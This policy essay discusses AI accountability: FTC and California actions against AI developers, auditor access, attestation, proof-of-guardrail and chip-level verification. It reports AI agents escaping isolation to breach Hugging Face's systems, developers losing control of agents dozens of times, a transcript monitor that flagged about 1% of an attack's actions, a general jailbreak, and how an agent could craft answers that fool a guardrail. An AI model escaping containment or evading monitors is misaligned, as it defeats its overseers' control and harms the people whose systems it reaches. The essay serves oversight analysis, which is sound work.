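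Consumer protection law can apply to a broken promise even where no AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to lie. If a regulator applied this test to Squarespace's statement to artists that their sites "won't be scanned" for AI training, it would ask whether a reasonable artist would take the statement as a guarantee, and whether it would affect the artist's choice of host or other protection.

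The FTC has already used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A safety commitment is harder to judge than a product's performance, because customers rarely see what happens during testing.

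Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A regulator can check a factual claim like "we monitor every test" against logs, so a company has reason to prefer "we take safety seriously," which commits it to almost nothing. SB 53 limits this vagueness by requiring a published framework, though the company's lawyers can still word it cautiously.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has announced no finding against either company.

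On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has ruled on the case, and its claims differ in status.

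| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents got around OpenAI's isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to investigators |
| OpenAI disclosed only 27 of those cases publicly | The state alleges this |
| OpenAI missed or ignored warnings and broke its own policies | The state alleges this |
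| OpenAI's assurances misled customers and the public | The state alleges this |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The state alleges this; OpenAI says it engaged constructively |

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. That may be true, but it does not answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

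*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total would depend on how the court counts violations, since a statement that reached many customers might count many times. A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require particular controls and regular tests of them, as CalPrivacy did with Hertz's opt-outs. Other states, including Florida, have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida alleges that the company concealed the product's risks (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

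Congress is considering three major AI proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In August, Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) called the third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step forward, but objected that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

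### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on access. With an ordinary account, an auditor can attack a model's safeguards and count the failures, but cannot tell whether the company has changed the model since. With access to a version without safeguards, an auditor can see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. To find out whether a monitor was switched on on a given day, an auditor needs the company's logs and settings and the chance to question its staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that tests of inputs and outputs alone miss problems that access to a model's internals and to company documents can reveal.

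Some developers granted deeper access in 2025, and testers found serious flaws. Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain several versions of its classifiers, including unprotected models for comparison. The testers found a jailbreak so general that Anthropic redesigned part of the system. The American testers also examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined two previously unknown security flaws with an attack on the model. In about half of their attempts, this would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

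METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Findings like this are good evidence that outside testers can discover what a company has missed. They are weaker evidence of how often such flaws occur, because the companies chose which systems to open to testers and when.

Developers usually control publication too. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see, and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but readers could not check this themselves.

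METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, whereas companies will hire their own auditors under the September 2026 Joint Commitment. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much that could matter. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this arrangement with a reformed one at randomly chosen plants. The reform assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements.

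Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not separate the effect of the payment changes from that of the repeated measurements. An AI regulator could adopt both the payment changes and the repeated measurements, but it would have more trouble finding auditors, because far fewer people can assess an AI monitoring system than can measure smoke.

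### How a machine proves what it is running

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the inspection, but the company can change the software afterward. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which software a machine is running, helps because a user's device can request a new one each time it connects.

1. **The machine measures its software.** As it starts, it computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. A protected part of the chip combines the hashes in order. If $c_i$ is the next component and $H$ is the hash function, the running record is

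$$R_i = H(R_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

   where $\|$ means joining two strings. Software that loads later cannot erase its predecessors from the record.

2. **The chip signs a report.** The report contains the final record, $R_n$, and a random number that the user's device has just chosen, which prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The chip signs both with a secret key that should never leave the hardware. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.

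3. **The device compares the record with a published build.** It checks the signature, then looks for $R_n$ on a public list of approved software. If the record is missing, the device refuses to send any data.

A matching record would mean little if nobody knew what the approved software did, so the developer has to publish the source code and a way to reproduce the build from it, or at least let researchers examine the finished program.

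Apple built Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, around this procedure. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promised that its servers would use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterwards and give even its own engineers no way to see it. These promises concern consent because a user who asks for a summary of a message has not agreed to let Apple store it.

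Each server measures its software and attests to the result. Apple publishes the measurements of every production build in a log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. A user's phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. The software has no remote login tool, so an engineer who wanted to read requests would need a different build. The phone would reject that build unless Apple added it to the public log. Apple also lets researchers run the server software on a Mac, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

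Apple could still list a build that stored people's messages. The log would preserve evidence of this, which is an improvement on a privacy policy, but someone would have to examine the build to discover it. Apple allowed itself up to 90 days to publish each software image after its measurement entered the log, so a bad build might run for weeks before researchers could inspect it. Apple also makes the chips and writes the phone software that performs the check.

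Attestation is weakest when the user distrusts the machine's owner. *TEE.fail* (2025) shows that a device built for under $1,000 can extract secret signing keys from Intel hardware by reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys can forge attestation reports. The paper reports no attack on Apple's servers, and someone has to open the machine to attach the device. But an AI company has physical access to every machine in its own data centre, so outsiders who distrust the company would also need seals, cameras or inspections there.

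### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to safety checks. If a developer advertises an agent that screens every answer with a well-known open-source guardrail, a user cannot tell whether the guardrail is there. The paper proposes running both the agent and the guardrail inside a protected area of the processor, which signs a report linking the answer to the guardrail's code. The user can verify the report without seeing the agent's instructions, which the developer may want to keep secret.

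According to the paper, a valid proof can still mislead. A dishonest developer could design the hidden agent to write answers that fool the guardrail, much as an outside attacker would. The guardrail would run exactly as published and approve those answers.

Honest developers have a similar problem. An attestation could have proved that Anthropic's transcript monitor ran unaltered on every action in Claude Mythos 5's attack, but it would not have revealed that the monitor flagged only about 1% of those actions. Likewise, an attested check on an agent's written answers proves nothing about a payment the agent made through a tool the check did not cover.

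Attestation is much more useful alongside an audit. Suppose an auditor tests one build of a classifier, finds it catches 95% of forbidden requests and publishes the result with the build's hash. If a server later attests to the same hash, users know the tested classifier is the one checking their requests. The hash must cover the model's weights and the threshold at which it blocks, because a company could otherwise disable the classifier by raising the threshold. Even then, the 95% applies only to attacks like those in the auditor's test.

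### What chips could verify

Some researchers also want to get evidence from the chips that train AI models. Their proposals would help most with rules based on the amount of computing, such as the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in SB 53. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that total, so a company would need roughly 30,000 such chips running for three months. A project of that size is difficult to hide, and the chips could keep a signed count of their operations.

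Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record a hash of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each hash by producing the training records and repeating parts of the run. If a forbidden project had used a fraction $p$ of all the chips, and inspectors checked $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

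$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of chips were used to break the limit and inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that each chip used in the violation still holds a usable record.

Chips could also help to prove their location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software of this kind. Someone who stole the chip's key could defeat the check by having a machine in the permitted place answer for the missing chip.

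| Question | What chip-level evidence could show |
|---|---|
| Did a training run exceed a computing limit? | Yes, if inspectors know about all the chips involved |
| Is a chip in the country its owner declared? | Approximately |
| Did a server run the approved model and classifier? | Yes, with attestation |
| Did the developer train on a particular article? | Possibly, if it kept complete records |
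| Did the article's author agree? | No |
| Is a customer using the answers for mass surveillance? | No |

Better chips would not change the last two answers. A processor does the same arithmetic on a licensed article as on an unlicensed one, and it has no more information than a classifier about why a customer wants an answer. Most consent commitments depend on facts like these, such as whether a work is licensed or what a customer intends.

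### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

All of this costs money, and critics fear that only the largest companies will be able to afford it. SB 53 addresses this concern by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. Attestation also adds little to the cost of running a model. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the chip's protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Paying engineers to publish and maintain a build that outsiders can inspect is probably a larger expense. Apple designed its own servers for the purpose, which few companies could do.

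Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The objection carries some weight against publication but much less against confidential inspection, because an auditor can read a document the public never sees. Proof-of-Guardrail also reveals the check while keeping the agent hidden. SB 53 allows redactions, but a company must explain them and keep the full text for five years. The public still has to trust that someone with access will check whether companies are abusing redactions.

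Box-ticking is the more serious worry. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer could apparently avoid the audit by concluding that a human still made the final decision.

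A better law would leave less to the company's judgement. It could specify which systems need an audit, let the auditor choose what to examine and require publication of failures as well as passes. Illinois has moved in this direction with a law that provides for annual third-party audits of AI developers, according to Huxiu. Audits under such a law can still become a formality if the developer selects and pays its own auditor every year. Factories in Gujarat had commissioned audits under that arrangement for more than a decade, but they cut their pollution only after researchers changed it.
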